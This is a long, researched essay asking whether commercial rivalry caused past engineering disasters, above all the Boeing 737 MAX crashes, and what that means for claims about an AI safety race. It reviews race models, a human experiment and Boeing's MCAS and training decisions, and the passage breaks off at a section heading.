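# Did commercial competition cause safety failures in engineered systems? The historical cases and what they show

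## What do arguments about AI risk take from past industrial disasters?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a race to the bottom on safety among the companies that build the most capable systems. In such a race, each firm reduces its safety effort to get ahead of its competitors or keep up with them, until all of them are less safe than any would have chosen to be without competitors. As precedents, these writers point to industrial disasters, most often the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision; the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands; and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

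AI developers have voiced the same worry. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 24 AI risks, and competitive dynamics was among the five they judged most severe. Those who rated this risk gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They thought the chance would fall to 7% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. These figures are expert opinion, based partly on history. One anonymous panellist, for example, expected firms to release models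 they knew to be harmful because the car and chemical industries had behaved that way.

### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Rivalry rewards the firm that reaches the market first or sells at the lowest price.
2. Safety work takes time and money.
3. A careful firm therefore loses ground to a careless one, and its managers can see this coming.
4. Nothing makes up the loss, because customers, courts and regulators do not punish the careless firm enough, or soon enough.
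5. So every firm cuts safety, including firms whose managers would rather not.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that firms with rigorous safety procedures will be slower, so an AI developer that holds back gives an advantage to less scrupulous ones. It adds that competition is likely to sweep along "even the companies that want to take more care".

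Arguments about AI risk contain much less about punishment, though they depend on how much firms pay for the harm they cause. A firm that had to pay for all of it would not gain from carelessness. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers an externality. Neither the firm nor its customers have reason to count this harm in full. Law, regulation, insurance or lost sales can make the firm bear the expected cost of the risk it creates, which economists call internalising the cost.

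Several authors who take AI races seriously concede that competition does not always produce a race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield ask in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why drug companies, which benefit from launching early, avoid one. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same concession and treats the outcome in any given industry as "an empirical question". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats the effects of competition as something to establish in each setting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the drug example but argues that it does not help with AI, because most AI applications need little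 or no approval, liability law is underdeveloped and customers struggle to judge safety.

### Who cites which disaster

Hendrycks and colleagues write that competitive pressures "have contributed to" major disasters, and they give three examples. Ford, losing sales to imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. Boeing hurried out a more fuel-efficient aircraft to match its European rival Airbus. At Bhopal, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide neglected maintenance and staff training as profitability fell. Hendrycks and colleagues name no competitor in the Bhopal case, and they link it to their argument only by writing, in one sentence, that people often attribute the disaster to competitive pressures. Elsewhere in the paper they discuss the Challenger space shuttle and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but they class those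 as organisational accidents and do not attribute them to a competitive race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to readers who hope that the most reckless companies will also be the most incompetent. They write that "corner-cutting is often competitive". Corner-cutting here means skipping or weakening a safety measure that the firm knew of, or should have known of, to save time or money. Their examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing. Both were giants of competitive industries before their scandals and still are. This is a fair answer to those readers, but it is weaker on the firms' motives. Yudkowsky and Soares write only that pressure to beat the competition on price and speed "seems" to have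 driven the two firms, and they give no evidence about the decisions themselves.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from the past. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call races to the bottom on safety "historically extremely common" and list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries could push the cost of poor safety onto others, and consumers and workers could seldom judge the danger. Once regulation made the companies pay that cost, they write, "the race goes away". They expect the same of AI, sector by sector, though they set aside military AI and admit that this has gone less well with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and regulators have been slow.

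The list of races conflicts with the drug example less than it first appears to, because most of the races date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, before modern safety regulation, while Askell and colleagues are writing about today's established industries. The dispute over the essay has not centred on history either. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects far more dangerous AI, disputes six of the essay's theses, on matters such as how fast AI will spread and whether people can control it. The claim about safety races is not one of the six.

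Both camps chose their example companies by outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares name two that cut corners and kept their leading positions. Narayanan and Kapoor name Uber's driverless-car unit, which Uber had to sell, and Cruise, which also developed driverless cars but lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more careful rival. Neither set of examples shows what share of companies that cut corners avoid such setbacks.

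Almost all of this writing discusses Boeing, but the writers disagree about what put pressure on the company. Hendrycks and colleagues point to competition from Airbus. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, drew a warning for AI companies in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), but it described pressure from profit and looming launch dates. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes Boeing's suppression of safety work to "business pressure", which it lists with other organisational hazards such as constant rush and weak internal controls. An MS NOW opinion piece, *Boeing's extraordinary 'sweetheart deal' is a slap in face to the victims* (2024), instead traces Boeing's decline to too little competition, saying that most other airliner makers had left the business and that a 1997 merger had put managers devoted to cost-cutting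 in charge. Because Boeing has been used to illustrate both too much competition and too little, the case needs closer examination before it can support either argument.

Some comparisons concern a disaster's aftermath rather than its causes, so they provide no evidence about competition. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge warned in February 2026 that the rush to market raises the risk of a "Hindenburg-style disaster" for AI, as Sample (2026) reported in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*. Futurism's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* quotes him as saying that the 1937 airship fire "destroyed global interest in airships".

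### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers lean on these disasters for three claims, and they often slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that competition caused, or helped to cause, these particular failures. Memos, testimony and accident reports can support or undermine it. A prediction about AI developers requires the broader claim that competition usually causes such failures, or at least makes them more frequent. Accident reports alone cannot establish that claim, which requires comparing firms or industries with more and less competition, including the many that had no such failures. For example, someone can believe that competition from Airbus pushed Boeing into building the 737 MAX and still doubt that rivalry between manufacturers makes flying more dangerous overall.

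The remaining claim is that nothing checks the process in time, and much of the disagreement is about how soon a check must come. A jury did hold Ford liable for the Pinto, but, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the verdict came too late for the people who had already died. A society can tolerate that delay in cars or meatpacking, where it learns from the first disasters and prevents later ones. People who expect an AI disaster to be irreversible cannot accept it, however well regulation has worked after past disasters.

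### Rivals, budgets and deadlines

"Pressure" can mean several things, and only competitive pressure bears directly on the race argument. Competitive pressure is the prospect of losing customers, orders or market position to a named or likely rival. Cost pressure is pressure to spend less, which may come from rivals but also from owners, budgets, debts or falling demand. Schedule pressure is pressure to finish by a date, whether a rival, a contract or a political sponsor set it. A monopolist with impatient shareholders faces cost pressure even without competitors. Union Carbide's cost-cutting at Bhopal also counts as a response to cost pressure until someone shows that a competitor caused the fall in profits.

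Arguments about AI risk can treat evidence about deadlines as if it were evidence about competition. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA before the loss of Challenger, with Three Mile Island and with Boeing. It describes how an organisation slowly comes to treat a breach of its own safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. One of the four mechanisms it describes is "production pressure", which makes safety checks look like obstacles and puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. The paper attributes this pressure at NASA to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times, and names no competing firm. At AI companies, it attributes the pressure to commercial competition among a few firms, with the rivalry between the United States and China adding to it. Because the paper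 uses the same term for both, a reader may not notice that the source of the pressure has changed. Challenger is good evidence that deadlines can wear down safety, but it does not show that competition can.

### Why a list of disasters cannot give a rate

Every case so far entered the discussion because something went badly wrong. Studying only such cases selects on the outcome and hides how often the suspected cause leads to disaster. Suppose 1,000 new products reach the market, 900 under heavy pressure from a rival and 100 under none, and 1% of each group fails disastrously. Nine of the ten disasters will involve a rival. Someone who reads only the ten accident reports will find competition in nearly all of them, even though it had no effect on the failure rate. To correct the mistake, they would also need to look at the 990 products that did not fail.

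Hindsight probably makes this worse. After a crash, investigators and journalists search years of emails for signs of haste. Nobody does the same for an aircraft that flew safely, so the hurry behind successful products mostly goes unnoticed.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of thirty-three studies that found the same organisational drift in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. They take this as a sign that drift is characteristic of organisations "managing risk under competitive pressure". But the finding fits just as well with drift that has nothing to do with competition, because the review found no industry without drift to compare.

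In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Because the players were not chosen for having caused an accident, the experiment avoids the selection bias of studying only disasters. But unlike manufacturers, the players had no courts, regulators or customers to fear. The result therefore supports the race argument's claim that competition creates a motive to neglect safety, but doesn't show whether anything restrains that motive.

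Studying only cases that ended in disaster does not weaken the modest claim, because that claim is about the causes of individual disasters, such as a plane crash.

### Four questions for each case

Whether a rival caused a given failure depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does evidence from the time show pressure from a rival at the decision that mattered? A competitor in the same market is not enough. Nor is pressure at some earlier point: a rival may push a firm into starting a project, while the fatal choice comes years later and for other reasons.

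2. Would the decision probably have been different without the rival? Firms with no serious competitor also like to save money. No document can settle this question outright, so the answer is a judgement of likelihood.

3. Did rivals under the same pressure do the same? The race argument predicts that they did. If they kept their standards, the explanation lies more with the management of the firm that failed. Some care is necessary here, because a firm that is behind may feel more pressure than the leader, as the players in the experiment apparently did, and because a rival may have cut the same corner and been lucky.

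4. Would other causes have been sufficient without the rival? Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents arise from a combination of factors and may have no single root cause. A weak regulator, a poor design or a management that punishes bad news may have been enough to produce the failure.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. Competition is a main cause if the evidence shows that the decision-makers had a rival in mind, the decision would probably have gone the other way without that rival, and nothing else would have been enough to cause the failure. It is a contributing cause if pressure from rivals demonstrably made the failure more likely, but other causes mattered as much or might have been enough on their own. The verdict is weak or no evidence if the rival appears only in later commentary, or if the record shows cost or schedule pressure with no competitor behind it. Competition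 may still have played a part in those last cases, since firms seldom write down that they are cutting a safety measure to beat a rival.

Even when the findings about the failing firm are clear, its rivals' conduct matters. A company can cut corners because it fears a competitor that never lowers its own standards. In that case, competition would have caused a disaster without a race to the bottom.

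## When does a rival give a firm reason to cut safety?

A rival can also give a firm a reason to be careful. If buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, the careful firm can charge more and the careless one loses customers. If the firm must also compensate the people it hurts, preventing accidents saves it money. Economists generally accept that such market forces push companies to invest in safety, as Askell and colleagues note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If markets worked well and everyone knew the risks, companies would spend as much on safety as is best for society.

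Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* sets out the costs an airline weighs. The airline pays for prevention, such as training and maintenance, and each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. It also pays for crashes, through wrecked aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost passengers. The expected cost of a flight's safety is e(S) + (1 − S)D, where S is the chance that the flight avoids a crash, e(S) is the cost of prevention per flight and D is the cost of a crash to the airline. This total is lowest when a little more prevention would cost as much as it saves in expected crash costs. An airline that offers less safety than that loses money by doing so, whatever its rivals do.

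The "bottom" in a race to the bottom is therefore the level of safety that minimises the firm's own costs, not zero safety. That level depends on D. If the law excuses the firm from half the damage it causes, D shrinks and that level falls.

An airline has a commercial reason to exceed this minimum if passengers will pay for more safety and can recognise a safer airline. If they can't tell airlines apart, no airline earns anything extra by being safer, and in the simplest version of the theory all of them provide only the minimum. Savage thinks this has not happened in practice. Passengers may not be able to rank the mainstream airlines, but they can recognise and avoid a "notorious" one.

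### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two manufacturers compete for an order that would earn the winner $10 billion in profit. Either can skip a series of safety tests and promise earlier delivery. If only one skips them, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points and its rival's falls by 5. Skipping the tests also adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the firm's product causes a disaster, which would do $60 billion of harm.

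The better chance of winning is worth 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million. The expected harm is 1% of $60 billion, or $600 million. A firm that would have to pay for half the harm has an expected cost of $300 million, so it skips the tests. If it would have to pay for all of the harm, its expected cost is $600 million, so it runs them. The decision changes when the firm's share of the harm reaches five-sixths.

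The rival faces the same choice. The table shows the change in one firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, compared with a market where both firms run the tests.

| This firm | Its rival | Firms pay half the harm | Firms pay all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 0 | 0 |
| Skips | Tests | +200 | −100 |
| Tests | Skips | −500 | −500 |
| Skips | Skips | −300 | −600 |

When firms pay for half the harm, each does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does. But if both skip them, their chances of winning the order are the same as if both had tested, and each firm is $300 million worse off. The people who bear the unpaid half of the harm lose another $600 million in total. This is a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war has the same structure, yet customers mostly gain from it. A race on safety is worse because part of the cost falls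 on people outside the contest.

When firms pay for all the harm they cause, each does better by testing, even if its rival doesn't. A firm that tests still loses an expected $500 million in orders to a rival that doesn't, but skipping the tests too would cost it $600 million. So a firm can lose orders to a less careful rival and still have no financial reason to skip testing itself.

### How the incentive to be careful fails

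Even where the law makes firms pay for everything, small changes to the example bring corner-cutting back.

The buyer in the example rewards early delivery and does not notice the missing tests. A buyer who did notice might refuse to order, in which case skipping the tests would lower the firm's chance of winning. But buyers often cannot tell. Askell and colleagues note that customers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software, and they expect complex AI systems to be similar. The firm's own managers may also misjudge the danger. If they believe that skipping the tests adds only half a percentage point of risk, they put the cost at $300 million instead of $600 million and skip the tests in good faith.

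A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. If the manufacturer is worth $20 billion, the most it can lose in a $60 billion disaster is $20 billion, and 1% of that is $200 million. Its owners have little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt the firm and one three times as large.

A firm also has less incentive to make its products safe when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as buyers. Only the law can make a firm take injuries to outsiders into account, and only if the victims can identify the firm responsible and win their case.

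Finally, the prize may be so large that even a firm that pays for all the harm skips the tests. If the order is worth $15 billion, raising the chance of winning it by 5 percentage points is worth $750 million to the firm. Paying for the harm doesn't deter the firm because this gain comes at its rival's expense. The order only moves from one firm to the other, so society gets nothing in return for the added danger.

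The advantage of being first varies a lot between industries. An early firm can take out patents, hire scarce specialists and win customers who find it costly to switch. A later one can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some researchers argue that late entrants often do better. Askell and colleagues accept this, and say their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

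Without a rival, no order is at stake, and a firm that skips the tests saves only what they would have cost, say $100 million. A firm that pays for half the harm still runs them, because its share would be $300 million. A firm that pays for a tenth has a share of only $60 million, so it skips them even without a competitor. When firms pay for little of the harm they cause, the wish to save money is enough to make them cut corners.

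### Does the danger grow with the number of rivals?

Formal models of AI races focus on contests where being first is worth a great deal. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

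A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and when µ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because the extra risk takes effect only if it wins. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if the formula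 gives more than 1. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, which reduces its expected loss from lowering safety by ε but, at a given s, leaves the gain unchanged.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

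Information about capability raises the danger because it helps a team judge when cutting safety is worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is.

However, adding teams does not always increase the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At µ = 10, the risk of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. For five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.4 at µ = 2 reduces the risk from 60% to zero. Enmity is probably towards the low end of this scale in ordinary industries, since a manufacturer seldom finds losing a sale to a competitor as bad as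 a disaster.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm may as well take part and hope to win, because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit it even if it stayed out.

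Governments cannot always make the race safer by restricting resources such as computing power. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster changes direction at the same critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can let them spend more on both safety and speed, so a restriction could increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

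### When everyone shares the disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a starker version of Dziuda's point. If a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, the risk cancels out of each one's decision, however large it is, and they all race as if it did not exist. Few industrial disasters hurt all competitors equally. An air crash hurts the airline responsible much more than its rivals. A study of Taiwan that Savage cites found that the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average, while demand for other airlines fell temporarily by about 5%. The firms in the historical cases therefore had a reason for caution that competitors facing a shared catastrophe might lack.

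The risk of a shared disaster can also make rivals hold back, if they can watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology can advance faster than safety knowledge, which grows at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, but mutual restraint is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm can then gain a long lead before its rival reacts.

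This finding about information is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, probably because of timing. The teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other. But openness has limits even when firms can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that can quickly detect when its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

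Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two motives that also appear in the worked example: the prize for winning and the harm a firm does not have to bear. In Gan's model, three competing AI labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan attributes 65% of the resulting difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. Making each lab bear all the harm would therefore leave a good part of the race in place. These percentages are only illustrative, because Gan chose the labs' sensitivity to the prize to make them race at an assumed speed. In this model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the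 way.

All of these models assume that being first is very profitable, and most also assume that firms must give up some safety to go faster. The models show what follows from these assumptions, but they can't show that the assumptions were true of an airliner or a car.

### What people did in a race experiment

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the idea on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They ran the experiment online with 471 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

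Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. An unsafe choice also paid 1.4 more units of game money than a safe one, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices the winner had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

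Participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time. Before collecting data, the two researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, but both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. People's general appetite for risk, measured by having them choose between gambles, did not predict whether they chose the unsafe option either.

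The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after these predictions failed. The opponent's last move best predicted a player's next one. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The finding that players who were behind leaned towards the unsafe option is less certain. Once the researchers accounted for recent moves, the effect depended on how they set up the regression. In the simpler versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. In the two fuller versions, players who were ahead played more safely when both players had just played safe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one version, and narrowly (p = 0.048). The experiment is stronger evidence that people respond to unsafe play with unsafe play than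 that falling behind makes them take more risks.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. Every participant had an opponent, so there was no comparison group without one, and the unsafe option paid more in each round anyway. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger a stranger for profit. The stakes were a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. Each player also decided alone, whereas a company's decision to drop a safety test may pass through engineers, lawyers and a board over several months, and any of them might object. An experiment with students would have much the same limits.

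### What history should look like if the theory is right

In theory, firms cut corners mostly where buyers cannot see it, such as in testing, software, training or maintenance. The problem should be worse where an accident would mainly hurt outsiders or cost more than the firm is worth, where a few large orders or an early launch decide who leads the market, and where a competitor is close behind. Savage adds two kinds of firm that may spend too little on safety even without a particular rival. An airline near bankruptcy can save on prevention now and leave its creditors and victims to bear the losses from later crashes, while a new airline may underspend because it lacks experience.

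In theory, a firm is less likely to cut safety when its buyers are well informed and return often, when it can pay for the harm it causes and expects to have to, and when it would lose little by reaching the market second. A firm with a long lead over its rivals should also be less tempted, although it may still want to save money. Two separate questions are how well liability and regulation have created these conditions in practice and whether accident statistics for whole industries fit the theory.

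A firm that pays for little of the harm it causes may cut corners with or without a rival, so these predictions do not yet separate competition from weak deterrence. If competition is responsible, safety should decline when a rival threatens and recover when the threat passes. The cuts should fall on work that delays a launch or raises the price, and competitors should start making similar cuts. If weak deterrence is responsible, monopolies and state bodies should have the same failures at similar rates. Such failures would show that a rival is not necessary, although one could still make them more frequent.

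## Did the Airbus A320neo cause the Boeing 737 MAX crashes?

Boeing changed its plans in 2011 because of the Airbus A320neo, and two of the 737 MAX aircraft it built as a result crashed within five months of each other. But the first crash came seven years after the change of plan. Boeing made many decisions in that time, and Airbus influenced some of them much more than others.

The main source, the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), concludes that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus led to cost-cutting that endangered passengers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the airlines and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A sceptical reader may discount the staff's judgements, which are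 often harsh, but the emails and meeting notes they quote are mostly Boeing's own. News stories such as Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* repeat the conclusion about financial pressure and so add no separate evidence.

### Why Boeing put new engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737 NG, which descended from a design the FAA certified in 1967. Boeing had been considering a completely new replacement since 2005, and at first the A320neo did not change that. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He said it was hard to find a business case for doing so and that the right answer was probably a new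 small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

That spring, according to a *New York Times* report that the staff cite, the head of American Airlines called the head of Boeing. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but he said it was about to order hundreds from Airbus, and Boeing would have to offer something similar soon to keep American's business. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, including 130 A320neos. It also agreed to take 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched that aircraft, the 737 MAX, at the end of August, with commitments for 496 from five airlines.

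Historical evidence of competitive pressure is seldom this clear. Boeing stated its intentions before the pressure began, a named customer was about to leave, and Boeing reversed its plans within months. Cost also favored re-engining the 737, which Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. But re-engining was just as cheap in January, when Albaugh still preferred a new aircraft. By August, Boeing had learned that a major customer would not wait for one.

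Putting new engines on an old design is not corner-cutting in itself. Airbus had just done it with the A320, and each earlier generation of the 737 had also brought new engines. Whether the MAX was safe depended on how Boeing dealt with the effects of the new engines.

### How one faulty sensor caused two crashes

The 737 sits low to the ground because Boeing designed it when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines of the 737 NG hang 17 inches above the ground, compared with at least 29 inches on Boeing's 757. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches.

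This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the nose was already high, adding thrust tended to raise it further. That could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift and the aircraft starts to fall. The control column's resistance also slackened as the pilot pulled back in a steep turn that manufacturers must demonstrate for the FAA, although FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing's engineers considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

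Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. If the sensor in use failed, the following happened.

1. The sensor reported a high angle of attack while the aircraft was flying normally.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser and pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots brought the nose back up.
4. The sensor still reported a high angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.
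5. If the pilots did not fully reverse each movement, the effects added up until they could no longer hold the nose up. Accident investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut the electrical power moving the stabiliser, but first they had to recognise the problem. The same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and caused false speed and altitude readings, and most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS.

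On 28 October 2018, an off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit of a Lion Air MAX bound for Jakarta. He worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the stabilizer trim cutout switches, which stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next day, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

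In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

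### The promise of no simulator training

After 2011, competition's influence is easiest to trace in Boeing's efforts to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots moving between versions of an aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which 737 NG pilots could complete on a computer. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that this was a "design objective" of the programme.

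In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first U.S. airline to order the MAX, agreeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing's concerns about cost, schedule and pilot training affected the design of the MAX's cockpit. Since 1982 most new airliners have had a central alerting system that tells pilots which fault to deal with first. The 737 did not have one, and current FAA rules would have required Boeing to add it to the MAX unless the FAA granted an exception. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that full compliance would bring considerable "cost and schedule risk" and affect training at airlines that already flew 737s.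 Boeing proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA accepted the argument. Some experts believe that the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

In 2013 an engineer proposed fitting the MAX with a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates a speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Boeing had already fitted one to the 787 Dreamliner. According to the House Transportation Committee, managers rejected the proposal because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training for pilots.

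The same concern affected how Boeing described MCAS. In May and June 2013, a group of employees discussing the issue warned in their notes that calling the software a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but present the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. According to an entry in Boeing's compliance database, every new term cost Boeing and the airlines money because they had to change their manuals and training. No senior managers took part, but a Boeing employee whose job included representing the FAA approved the plan.

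In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it thought pilots could finish in about two hours. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, kept defending the decision. In 2017 he talked one foreign airline out of giving its pilots simulator sessions, and that December he told a colleague that he saved the company a "sick amount" of money. Three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing asked the FAA to set the training for MCAS at Level A, which only requires pilots to read about it.

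Boeing cut corners here to save money, but the role of Airbus is less direct. Boeing's quoted reasons for rejecting the airspeed system and playing down MCAS are costs and training, not Airbus. Competition probably influenced Boeing through its customers. Southwest could more easily demand a penalty clause because it could have bought from Airbus, and Boeing could offer 737 operators cheap retraining more easily than Airbus could. But airlines would want cheap training from a monopolist too. Even without Airbus, Boeing would have had to persuade them to replace older 737s that still flew well.

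### Clocks and test hours

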